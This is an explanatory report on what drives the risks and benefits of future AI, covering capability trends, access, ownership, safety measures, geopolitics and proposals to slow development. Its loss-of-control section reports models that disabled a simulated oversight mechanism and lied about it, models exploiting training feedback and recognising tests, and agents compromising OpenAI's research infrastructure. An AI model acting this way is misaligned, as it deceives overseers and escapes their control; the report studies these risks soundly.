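# What determines the risks and opportunities of future AI: capability, access, ownership, use, safety measures and geopolitics

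## The six factors, and why capability alone does not decide the outcome

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field concerned with machines that carry out tasks that otherwise need human intelligence. Much of the current attention goes to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Each of these systems is built around a model, a very large neural network whose numerical settings, or parameters, developers adjust by training it on vast amounts of data. Training and running models both take a lot of processing power, known as compute. A single model can draft a contract, write software and plan an experiment, but it can also make harmful mistakes or help a criminal write malware.

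The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) attributes the risks and opportunities of future AI to what a model can do and how people use it. Geopolitics, access, ownership, safety measures and public attitudes shape both. This account, from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises UK ministers on scientific evidence, is broader than the common view that whether future systems do more good or more harm depends on how capable they become.

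The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote the paper between April and September 2023 with contributions from more than 50 experts. The government released it that October as one of three discussion documents for the following week's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to the accompanying press release, the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023). The paper combines expert opinion with published evidence and carries a notice that it is not government policy. In its fuller report on the same project, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), GO-Science acknowledged that the short summit timetable may have led it to miss some evidence and perspectives.

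Part of the purpose was to draw attention away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The experts' estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to never. GO-Science thought the question might not be productive, since a model could far surpass people at some tasks, lag behind them at others, and still be dangerous or very useful. It added that a new capability creates a new risk only if the arrangements for managing that capability also fail.

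### What each factor means

Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, and how reliably it does so. One widely used measure, from the AI testing organisation METR, is the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The figure covers software work only, and a system that fails half the time is too unreliable to run something like a payroll unsupervised.

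Access concerns who can run, modify or pay to use a system, and at what price. In 2023 most leading developers kept their models closed, so outsiders could use them only through the owner's service. But Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model, meaning that people could download its parameters and run or alter the model themselves.

Ownership covers who controls the systems and the hardware behind them, and who receives the income. The UK Government paper predicted that only a few companies would build frontier models in the near future, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

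Use covers how widely people and organisations adopt AI, which tasks they use it for, and how much autonomy they give it, meaning how far it can act without a person approving each step. The number of people who use OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT each week roughly quadrupled between mid-2024 and late 2025, to about 800 million. User counts do not measure autonomy, however, because they include both a clerk who asks for a summary of an invoice and a firm that lets the system pay it. Use also depends on public attitudes, because people who distrust a system tend to avoid it or supervise it closely.

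Safety measures are the technical and organisational steps that reduce harm from misuse or malfunction. They include safeguards, which stop harmful requests or actions, and work on alignment, which is how closely a system pursues what its developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025, after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

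The last factor, geopolitics, is how states compete or cooperate over AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained for a fraction of what Western competitors spent, and China has since become the leader in open-weight models. Over the same period, US policy shifted its emphasis from safety towards growth and global leadership.

GO-Science treats access and ownership as one factor. Its 2026 scale for "distribution and model access" runs from a few companies and countries monopolising development, with high costs and restricted releases, to many competing developers whose systems everyone can afford. But access and ownership can vary separately. One firm can own a system that everyone uses, or twenty firms can each own a system that only licensed laboratories may use. Access most directly affects how many people can do something with a model, while ownership most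 directly affects who is paid and who sets the terms. In one of GO-Science's 2023 scenarios, a single company sells an AGI-like system at a price most people can afford. In another, technology giants tightly control access. Both received the lowest access score, 1 out of 5, although very different numbers of people would be able to misuse or benefit from the systems.

### An expression for harm

GO-Science contrasted two possible worlds: one in which states cooperate and a handful of powerful models stay under close control, and a divided one full of weaker models that anyone can download. It expected the dangers in each to differ greatly. A simple expression makes the comparison easier to follow. For harm that arrives in separate events, such as a fraud, a cyberattack or an accident:

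*Expected harm per year = people with access × share who attempt harm or suffer a failure × chance that it succeeds despite safety measures × damage per event*

For an accident, "succeeds" means that the malfunction gets past any checks and causes damage. The table applies the expression to two imaginary systems. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Invented figures | Strong model, vetted users only | Weaker model, open to the public |
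|---|---|---|
| People with access | 2,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Share who attempt harm or suffer a failure in a year | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Resulting attempts or failures | 1 | 20,000 |
| Chance of success despite safety measures | 20% | 1% |
| Damage per event | £100 million | £500,000 |
| Expected harm per year | £20 million | £100 million |

An attempt with the strong model is 20 times as likely to succeed and does 200 times the damage if it succeeds, yet the weaker model produces five times the expected harm because it is used in far more attempts. If the owner of the strong model opened it to the same 20 million people, with the same share of bad actors and failures as in the general public, expected harm would rise to £400 billion a year without any change in capability. To return to £20 million through safeguards alone, the developer would have to cut the chance of success from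 1 in 5 to 1 in 100,000.

The averages don't show how often events occur. The weaker model causes about 200 events a year, which police, insurers and engineers can learn from. The strong model, in its vetted form, causes about one every five years, so a first few years without an event would be poor evidence that it was safe. The average is also the wrong measure if a single event could do damage from which a society does not recover.

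Researchers already use this kind of multiplication. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. They enter each quantity as a range, so the result is a spread of possible losses rather than a single average. They first estimate the harm without AI; what AI adds to it is called "uplift". In the invented case above, if the same 20,000 attempts would have taken place without AI, with half the chance of success and the same damage, the weaker model accounts for only £50 million of the £100 million.

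They criticize developers' current practice, which is mostly to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and apply safety measures when a model crosses one. Tests for these capabilities measure a source of risk, but they don't show who would use the capability, against which target, or how much a given safeguard reduces the harm.

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine types of cyberattack and estimated that the AI of the time raised total risk in seven. None of the four terms was the most important in every case. Depending on the attack, AI increased the number of attempts, improved the chance of success or put more valuable victims within reach. These results are tentative. Nine human experts gave estimates for one attack type, language models simulating experts supplied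 estimates for the whole set, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Still, the results make it hard to justify monitoring only one term. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also converts capability tests into risk estimates, for attackers acting alone, and finds that mitigations can lower the estimated risk significantly.

The terms in any such product are not independent. A more capable model may raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, the damage it does, and the number of people who try. Wider access can lower risk as well as raise it, because more outside developers can then find faults, as GO-Science noted of open models.

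### The matching expression for benefit

Benefit follows the same pattern:

*Expected benefit per year = people with access × share who put the system to productive use × chance that it does the work adequately × gain per user*

Suppose that 90% of the strong model's 2,000 vetted users put it to productive use, that it works for 80% of those, and that each of them gains £500,000 a year, for a total of £720 million. Suppose also that 40% of the public use the weaker model productively, that it works for half of them, and that each of them gains £500, for a total of £2 billion. The weaker model again has the larger total effect, this time a benefit. Access is a factor in both the harm and benefit calculations, so restricting it reduces both. Measures that screen out malicious users or block dangerous requests can in principle reduce harm alone, though in practice an imprecise filter also blocks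 legitimate work.

Economists build their estimates in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9%) by the productivity effect on each (175.1%) and by labour's share of costs (57%) to get a gain of about 19.9% of GDP over ten years. That result depends nearly entirely on capability. The calculation omits how many firms adopt AI, and it applies a projection from consulting, data analysis and management tasks to every exposed task in the economy. An OECD paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, combines the gain per task with the exposure of each activity and likely adoption rates. For the countries most exposed to AI, it estimates 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of additional labour productivity growth a year, which would compound to roughly 4% to 14% over a decade. The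 two studies measure somewhat different things, so adoption cannot explain the whole gap, but an estimate that omits adoption is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

### Harms that are not separate events

Some of the largest possible effects of AI do not fit the harm expression. When a company replaces its bookkeepers with software that works as intended, there is no attacker, malfunction or failed safeguard. The total effect also cannot be found by adding up individual cases. If one firm automates bookkeeping, the few people who lose their jobs can look for the same work at other firms, but if every firm does so within the same two years, no such jobs are left. Concentrated power similarly builds up through sales, investments and contracts that may each be unobjectionable.

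In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called risks of this kind structural, to distinguish them from misuse and accidents. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one contested interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and so contributed to the war even though the trains ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also count monopoly and labour displacement as structural risks. More recent work keeps the division. Bengio and colleagues list labour market impacts under systemic risks, separately from malicious use and malfunctions, and Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method extends to diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

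Ownership and geopolitics are also not terms in the expression, but they affect the terms that are. An owner changes the number of people with access by setting the price and deciding whom to admit, and changes the chance that an attempt succeeds by deciding how much to spend on safeguards. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how pressure on an owner can affect engineering decisions. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the braking off because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

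Rivalry between states can have a comparable effect. A military that expects its adversary's weapons to act at machine speed has a reason to remove human approval from its own, even if it knows this makes accidents more likely. Weak cooperation also limits safety rules, because oversight then reaches developers in only some jurisdictions. In the nuclear case, geopolitics may bypass the expression. If AI made it easier to track hidden missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing them and escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

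### Loss of control: capability, propensity and opportunity

The argument that several conditions have to coincide also applies to the most extreme risk in the literature. Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree sharply about it: some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues make it depend on three conditions:

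- **Capability:** the system can undermine human control, for instance by concealing its behaviour, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to shut it down.
- **Propensity:** it tends to use those abilities harmfully, either because someone directs it to or because it is misaligned, with goals that conflict with its developers' or users' intentions.
- **Opportunity:** people deploy it where it has, or can gain, the means to do harm. This depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources it can reach, and which actions it has permission to take.

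Laboratory experiments show that the first two can appear without the third. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled an oversight mechanism and, when questioned, made false statements about what they had done. The mechanism was simulated, so no real control was lost. A model with access to cloud computing could try to create new computing resources or copy itself elsewhere, but a customer service chatbot without that access could not, whatever its tendencies.

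In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough for loss of control to occur. That part of their assessment is quickly becoming outdated. They also reported that the length of tasks agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months, and in June GO-Science noted early signs of agents handling tasks that take weeks.

The conditions influence one another, as the terms in the harm expression do. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them, which can strengthen unwanted behaviour. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a good test result may be weak evidence of their propensities in ordinary use. People control opportunity more directly than the other conditions, by granting or withholding access and permissions.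 Competition gives them reasons to grant more, because a system that needs approval for every step is slower and costs more to run than a rival's that does not.

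## Capability: what drives it and what it changes

### Compute, algorithms and data

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next fragment of text in a vast collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the errors smaller. The amount of arithmetic depends on the size of the model and the amount of text:

*Training compute ≈ 6 operations × number of parameters × number of text fragments*

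Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. With more compute, a developer can train a larger model, use more text or both. Prediction errors fall fairly regularly as the model and the amount of text grow, but each equal improvement takes more compute than the last.

Algorithms determine how much capability a developer gets from each operation. Researchers often multiply the amount of compute by the efficiency of the algorithms and call the product "effective compute". If a company uses 2.5 times as much compute as a year ago, and its new methods need half as many operations for the same result, its effective compute has grown fivefold.

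Data limits what a model can learn. The internet holds plenty of computer code but very little about how an experienced insurer settles a disputed claim. Developers have partly made up for the shortage with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a checker scores the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This method uses compute to produce new training material, but it works only where a checker can tell a good answer from a bad one. That is one reason models have improved faster at programming than at negotiation.

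The supply of compute is still growing quickly, but more slowly than before. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Progress in capability sped up over part of the same period. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also from Epoch AI, reports that the best score on an index of many tests rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. On that index, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, about 154. The speedup roughly coincided with the turn to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering, so better methods probably explain much of it. But total chip sales are only a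 loose guide to what the leading companies spend on training.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR calls its measure of task length the time horizon. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then runs a model on the same tasks. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

*Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)ᵇ)*

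The exponent *b* sets how steeply success falls. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the chance is 50%.

The 12-hour figure that the Government Office for Science cites is for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Growth from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months means a doubling about every three months, but this result depends heavily on which two models are compared. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) looked at more of the data in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and the two who gave estimates put the doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. Both are well below the seven months that Bengio and colleagues reported.

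The frontier has also moved past twelve hours, and the current horizon has become difficult to measure precisely. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warned in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure. Measuring a horizon of several weeks requires tasks that take skilled people several weeks, and such tasks are expensive to write and time.

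The horizon describes how difficult a task is for people, and the model may finish it in minutes. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Even within software, nobody knows which horizon would let a company do without its engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough, and began to forecast from other measures as well, including how much AI speeds up programmers.

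### AI that does AI research

Much of the work of improving an AI model is software work. A researcher thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code, runs an experiment and keeps the change if it helps. AI agents, which carry out long sequences of actions towards a goal, can now do a good deal of this. If they shorten the cycle, better models arrive sooner and may shorten the next cycle further. The industry calls a full version of this loop recursive self-improvement.

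METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 looking for signs that AI R&D was accelerating. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

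METR's small experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight. The pilot covers only one task. It also compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

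At OpenAI, the gains vary greatly from task to task. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000 a day.

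OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published earlier, in September, under the same main title, describes how people and agents divide the work. By mid-August, the research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and people still chose the research priorities.

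The parts that people still do can hold back the whole. For work done in sequence:

*Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time not accelerated + share accelerated ÷ its speed-up)*

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research. Kwa, a METR researcher, uses a strict version of this argument to explain why a surge in code may bring only modest progress, though others at METR disagree with the model. Researchers can shift their time towards whatever AI does well, which weakens the limit. Compute may be a firmer limit, since agents can propose experiments faster than a company can find chips to run them.

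It is also unclear whether the acceleration will sustain itself. If the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months and better AI makes each later doubling take 20% less time than the one before, all the doublings would fit into five years. In practice, progress would be very fast until it reached some physical limit. If good ideas become harder to find and each doubling takes 20% longer, progress slows even though AI is helping. Nobody has reliably measured whether doublings are getting faster or slower. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concluded from early results on a test called InnovationEval that it cannot yet do so. The two findings are compatible, because AI can speed up researchers a great deal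 without being able to replace them.

METR's estimate had a large effect on forecasts. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads rapidly to superhuman AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of that scenario. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that a company would rather keep than the world's best human research team, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

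These forecasts deserve attention, but they are not fully independent of METR, whose report was their largest single source of evidence. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model put the chance of this much acceleration by November below 4%. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Since the group's view changed that much in nine months, it may have to change again, in either direction.

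### Which trajectories still fit

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* sets out four paths for AI capability up to 2030, and GO-Science sets out three. None of these paths is a forecast, and GO-Science declined to estimate how likely its own are.

| OECD | GO-Science | Systems in 2030, according to GO-Science | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling | No equivalent | Even its lowest score means substantial gains on mid-2026 | Agents' success rates on research tasks at OpenAI generally rose between January and July |
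| Slowing | Slowed | Outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Growth in chip sales is below its 2023 rate, but no slowdown shows in capability |
| Continuing | Continued | Match most people at most cognitive tasks | Consistent with progress so far |
| Accelerating | Taken off | Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed |

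The scenario in which AI progress stalls now looks the hardest to defend. The OECD's work contributed to the February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, and models have improved markedly since then. Even if progress stopped tomorrow, today's systems would be stronger than those the OECD considered.

AI progress could still slow after 2028, as it does in GO-Science's slow scenarios. Fast progress in 2026 rules out none of the causes GO-Science gives: shortages of compute, limits of current model designs, a lack of good data on specialised work, and a conflict that disrupts the supply of chips. In these scenarios, AI systems in 2030 do well-defined tasks about as well as a competent assistant, and speed up AI research without fully automating it. AI had nearly reached that level on both points by September 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry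 out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

GO-Science's fastest path, in which AI outperforms experts from 2029, may also be too slow, since the AI Futures Project thinks this could well happen before 2028. Whether to expect continued or accelerating progress depends on whether the speed-up at Anthropic also appears at other companies and in work without clear right answers. The lower estimate of 1.4 times, which includes other developers, is a good reason not to treat acceleration as settled.

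### Best performance and the reliable minimum

These measures mostly describe what models can do at their best. An operator cannot tell from an average score whether a model will answer the same easy question correctly every time.

Suppose two models each answer 95% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. One always fails the same 5%, so repetition does not change its score, and users can learn which questions to avoid. The other fails at random, so its chance of answering any given question correctly five times in a row is about 77%, and users can't predict which attempts will fail.

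METR's data show how far performance falls when the standard is stricter. For Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability shrinks to about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. Putting those two values into the formula for METR's curve gives horizons for stricter standards:

| Required success rate | Length of task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | About 18 minutes |
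| 99% | About 20 seconds |

The last row extrapolates the curve far beyond what the tests can support, since a few badly designed short tasks would be enough to distort it. Still, the general pattern matters to anyone who wants to remove human checks. If a firm pays 1,000 people a month using a system that is right 97% of the time, about 30 payments will be wrong each month, even if the system can also prove theorems. Errors compound in long tasks. At 97% reliability per step, a job of 20 independent steps comes out right only 54% of the time unless someone or something catches the errors. Safe use therefore depends on the worst performance an operator can expect in ordinary conditions, and on whether anyone would notice it.

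A model that is too unreliable for a hospital can still be reliable enough for a criminal, because an attacker who can try repeatedly and see which attempt worked needs only an occasional success. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65%.

### Why benefit and harm grow together

In the earlier expressions for harm and benefit, a more capable model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, whether the user is defending a network or breaking into one. Developers cannot easily train a model only in the helpful uses of a skill, because it has to find a software flaw before it can repair it, and attackers also need to find flaws. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, the class of models it was then using in its research, after preliminary signs that the models might have critical cyberattack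 capabilities.

Automating AI research creates both opportunities and risks too. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. But it would speed up the arrival of models that make those defences necessary, and nothing guarantees that the defensive work will come first.

Greater capability can increase both the benefits and the harms of AI, but it does not determine the outcome by itself. GO-Science's "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" scenarios both receive the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5, but their security scores differ. Security scores 4 in Slow Burn, where defences generally keep pace with attacks, and 2 in Open Frontier, where strong models spread widely and attackers gain the advantage.

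### Tools that raise capability

Governments have long funded research to increase capability, and the effects of this funding can be large, slow and hard to direct. In 2004, when few others took neural networks seriously, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began to fund a small programme on them led by Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton's group produced its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and much of the commercial gain went to American companies.

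Public compute is quicker to provide but small compared with private clusters. The UK opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 AI chips, in July 2025, when the largest private cluster already had well over 100,000. A machine of that size lets universities study models and build specialised ones, but it does little to advance the capabilities of the leading models.

Energy supply and planning permission can limit AI capability, because developers cannot train models in a data centre that has no power connection. In 2025 the US government ordered faster federal permits for large data centres, and the UK began to designate AI Growth Zones with easier access to power and planning approval. Construction takes years, so most of the effect on capability is still to come. Some of the effect will also be to move projects between countries, since a quick permit in one country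 may attract a data centre that a company would otherwise have built elsewhere.

### Limits on training and proposals to slow down

Governments can restrict another country's compute through chip export controls, but at home they have mostly used training compute to decide which developers must report or take precautions. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. Neither rule capped the size of a run. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold also corresponds to increasingly capable systems. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about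 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years.

A threshold based on results avoids that problem but is harder to measure. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its private report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had passed an early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) took METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the factor-of-2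 threshold. Reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that judges its own compliance has a lot of room to decide whether it has crossed the threshold.

Calls for a general slowdown have had little visible effect so far. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and none of the leading ones did. By September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also urged the industry to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. METR estimated that in the following month Anthropic was moving at twice its earlier pace.

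OpenAI has provided the most detailed record of an actual restriction. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It then tightened security for the Astra models on 7 August. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to them fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, and the total in the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed. The restriction took computing power away from the models that worried OpenAI most, but limiting one class of model does little to slow research overall if the chips can be used for another.

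Advocates of a wider slowdown argue that the extra time would be useful. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, and would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. But a pause would make patients and firms wait longer for useful systems, and a country that paused alone could lose its lead to one that did not. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, a one-year pause that covered training but not chip production would also end with far more hardware ready for use, and capability might then jump.

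Much therefore depends on whether outsiders can see how companies use their chips. In November the AI Futures Project proposed verified disclosure of how developers divide their compute, and then a plan to pace development by reallocating it. METR planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

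## Access: how capabilities spread beyond the leading developers

A new capability usually appears first at one of the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. How long it stays there depends on how fast training gets cheaper, and on whether the company sells or publishes the model or someone steals it.

### Cheaper training helps both followers and leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what a developer gets for its money:

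*p = fₐ(fₕ(i))*

Here *i* is spending on training compute, *fₕ* converts money into computing operations, and *fₐ* converts operations into performance, *p*. Better hardware improves *fₕ* and better algorithms improve *fₐ*. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over roughly that period, the number of operations a dollar could buy doubled about every two years, while the number required halved every nine months because of better algorithms. Together, these trends cut costs about 3.6-fold a year.

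The savings lower the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also let a given budget buy more performance, so the richest developers can go further than before (the performance effect). Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) had earlier described the same two effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*.

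Suppose efficiency triples each year, and the leader spends $1 billion on a training run while a follower spends $10 million. The follower needs a hundredfold gain to match today's leader, which takes ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or about 4.2 years. By then, the leader, still spending $1 billion, gets 100 times as much effective compute as it does today. The table shows each developer's effective compute, with the leader's present level set to 1.

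| Years from now | Follower spending $10 million | Leader spending $1 billion | Leader doubling its budget every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 27 | 76 |
| 4.2 | 1 | 100 | About 430 |

The last column is the most realistic for the leader, since Pilz and colleagues report that the largest investors were doubling their spending about every two years. Leaders also keep their best methods secret. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. If secrecy slowed the follower's efficiency gains to one doubling a year, the follower would need 6.6 years to match today's leader.

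The value of a lead in compute depends on the task, and a hundredfold lead does not make a model a hundred times more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and everyone else could catch up. In trading or litigation, by contrast, a slightly better system can win most of the rewards. The Government Office for Science expects both patterns by 2030, with a few companies probably still dominating the frontier while many capabilities behind it become cheap commodities. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, many customers still pay for the most capable closed model because it can do new and more valuable tasks, but the cost of a given task falls sharply once an open model can do it.

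### When a head start helps defenders

Dangerous capabilities also tend to appear first at the largest developers. This gives defenders a chance to use the stronger model, for instance to find and repair software flaws, before attackers have anything comparable. They succeed if they can find a flaw and write a fix, and users can install it, before the capability spreads. Suppose attackers get an equivalent model after 26 weeks, and defenders need four weeks to find a flaw and eight to write and test the fix. Users then have 14 weeks to install it. A browser that updates itself will meet that deadline, but a hospital that updates its equipment once a year may not.

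Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after developers had published the fixes but before users received them.

In some fields a stronger model may not help defenders enough. As Pilz and colleagues point out, even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker model. The advantage of a stronger model also shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling, though a rich defender can still run more copies of its model than an attacker can. And a head start is useless if the developer doesn't test for the dangerous capability, since malicious users may then discover it first. For these reasons, Tucker and colleagues doubted that wider access necessarily increases misuse overall.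 They thought the result would depend on whether attack or defence has the natural advantage in a field, and on how many people adopt the defences.

### Prices, downloads, distillation and theft

Most people who use an AI capability buy access from a company that trained a model, and prices have fallen sharply. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared what models cost to run on hacking tasks in July 2026. Tasks that both Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released about five months later, solved every time cost an average of $12.50 with Claude and $0.28 with DeepSeek. The same money therefore buys about 45 times as many attempts with the newer model. Falling prices alone do not take away a company's control over the access it sells, because it can still refuse a customer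 or close an account.

Once a developer releases a model's weights (another name for its parameters), it cannot block anyone who has downloaded them, but not everyone has the hardware to run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so most users will rent machines. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's performance within a year.

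In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This can be cheap. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $10 per million output tokens (fragments of text), according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), so a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000. The stronger model's owner sees only a customer asking questions, and the distiller can spread those questions over many accounts. But distillation cannot start until outsiders can use the stronger model, so a developer that relies on it will usually be some way behind.

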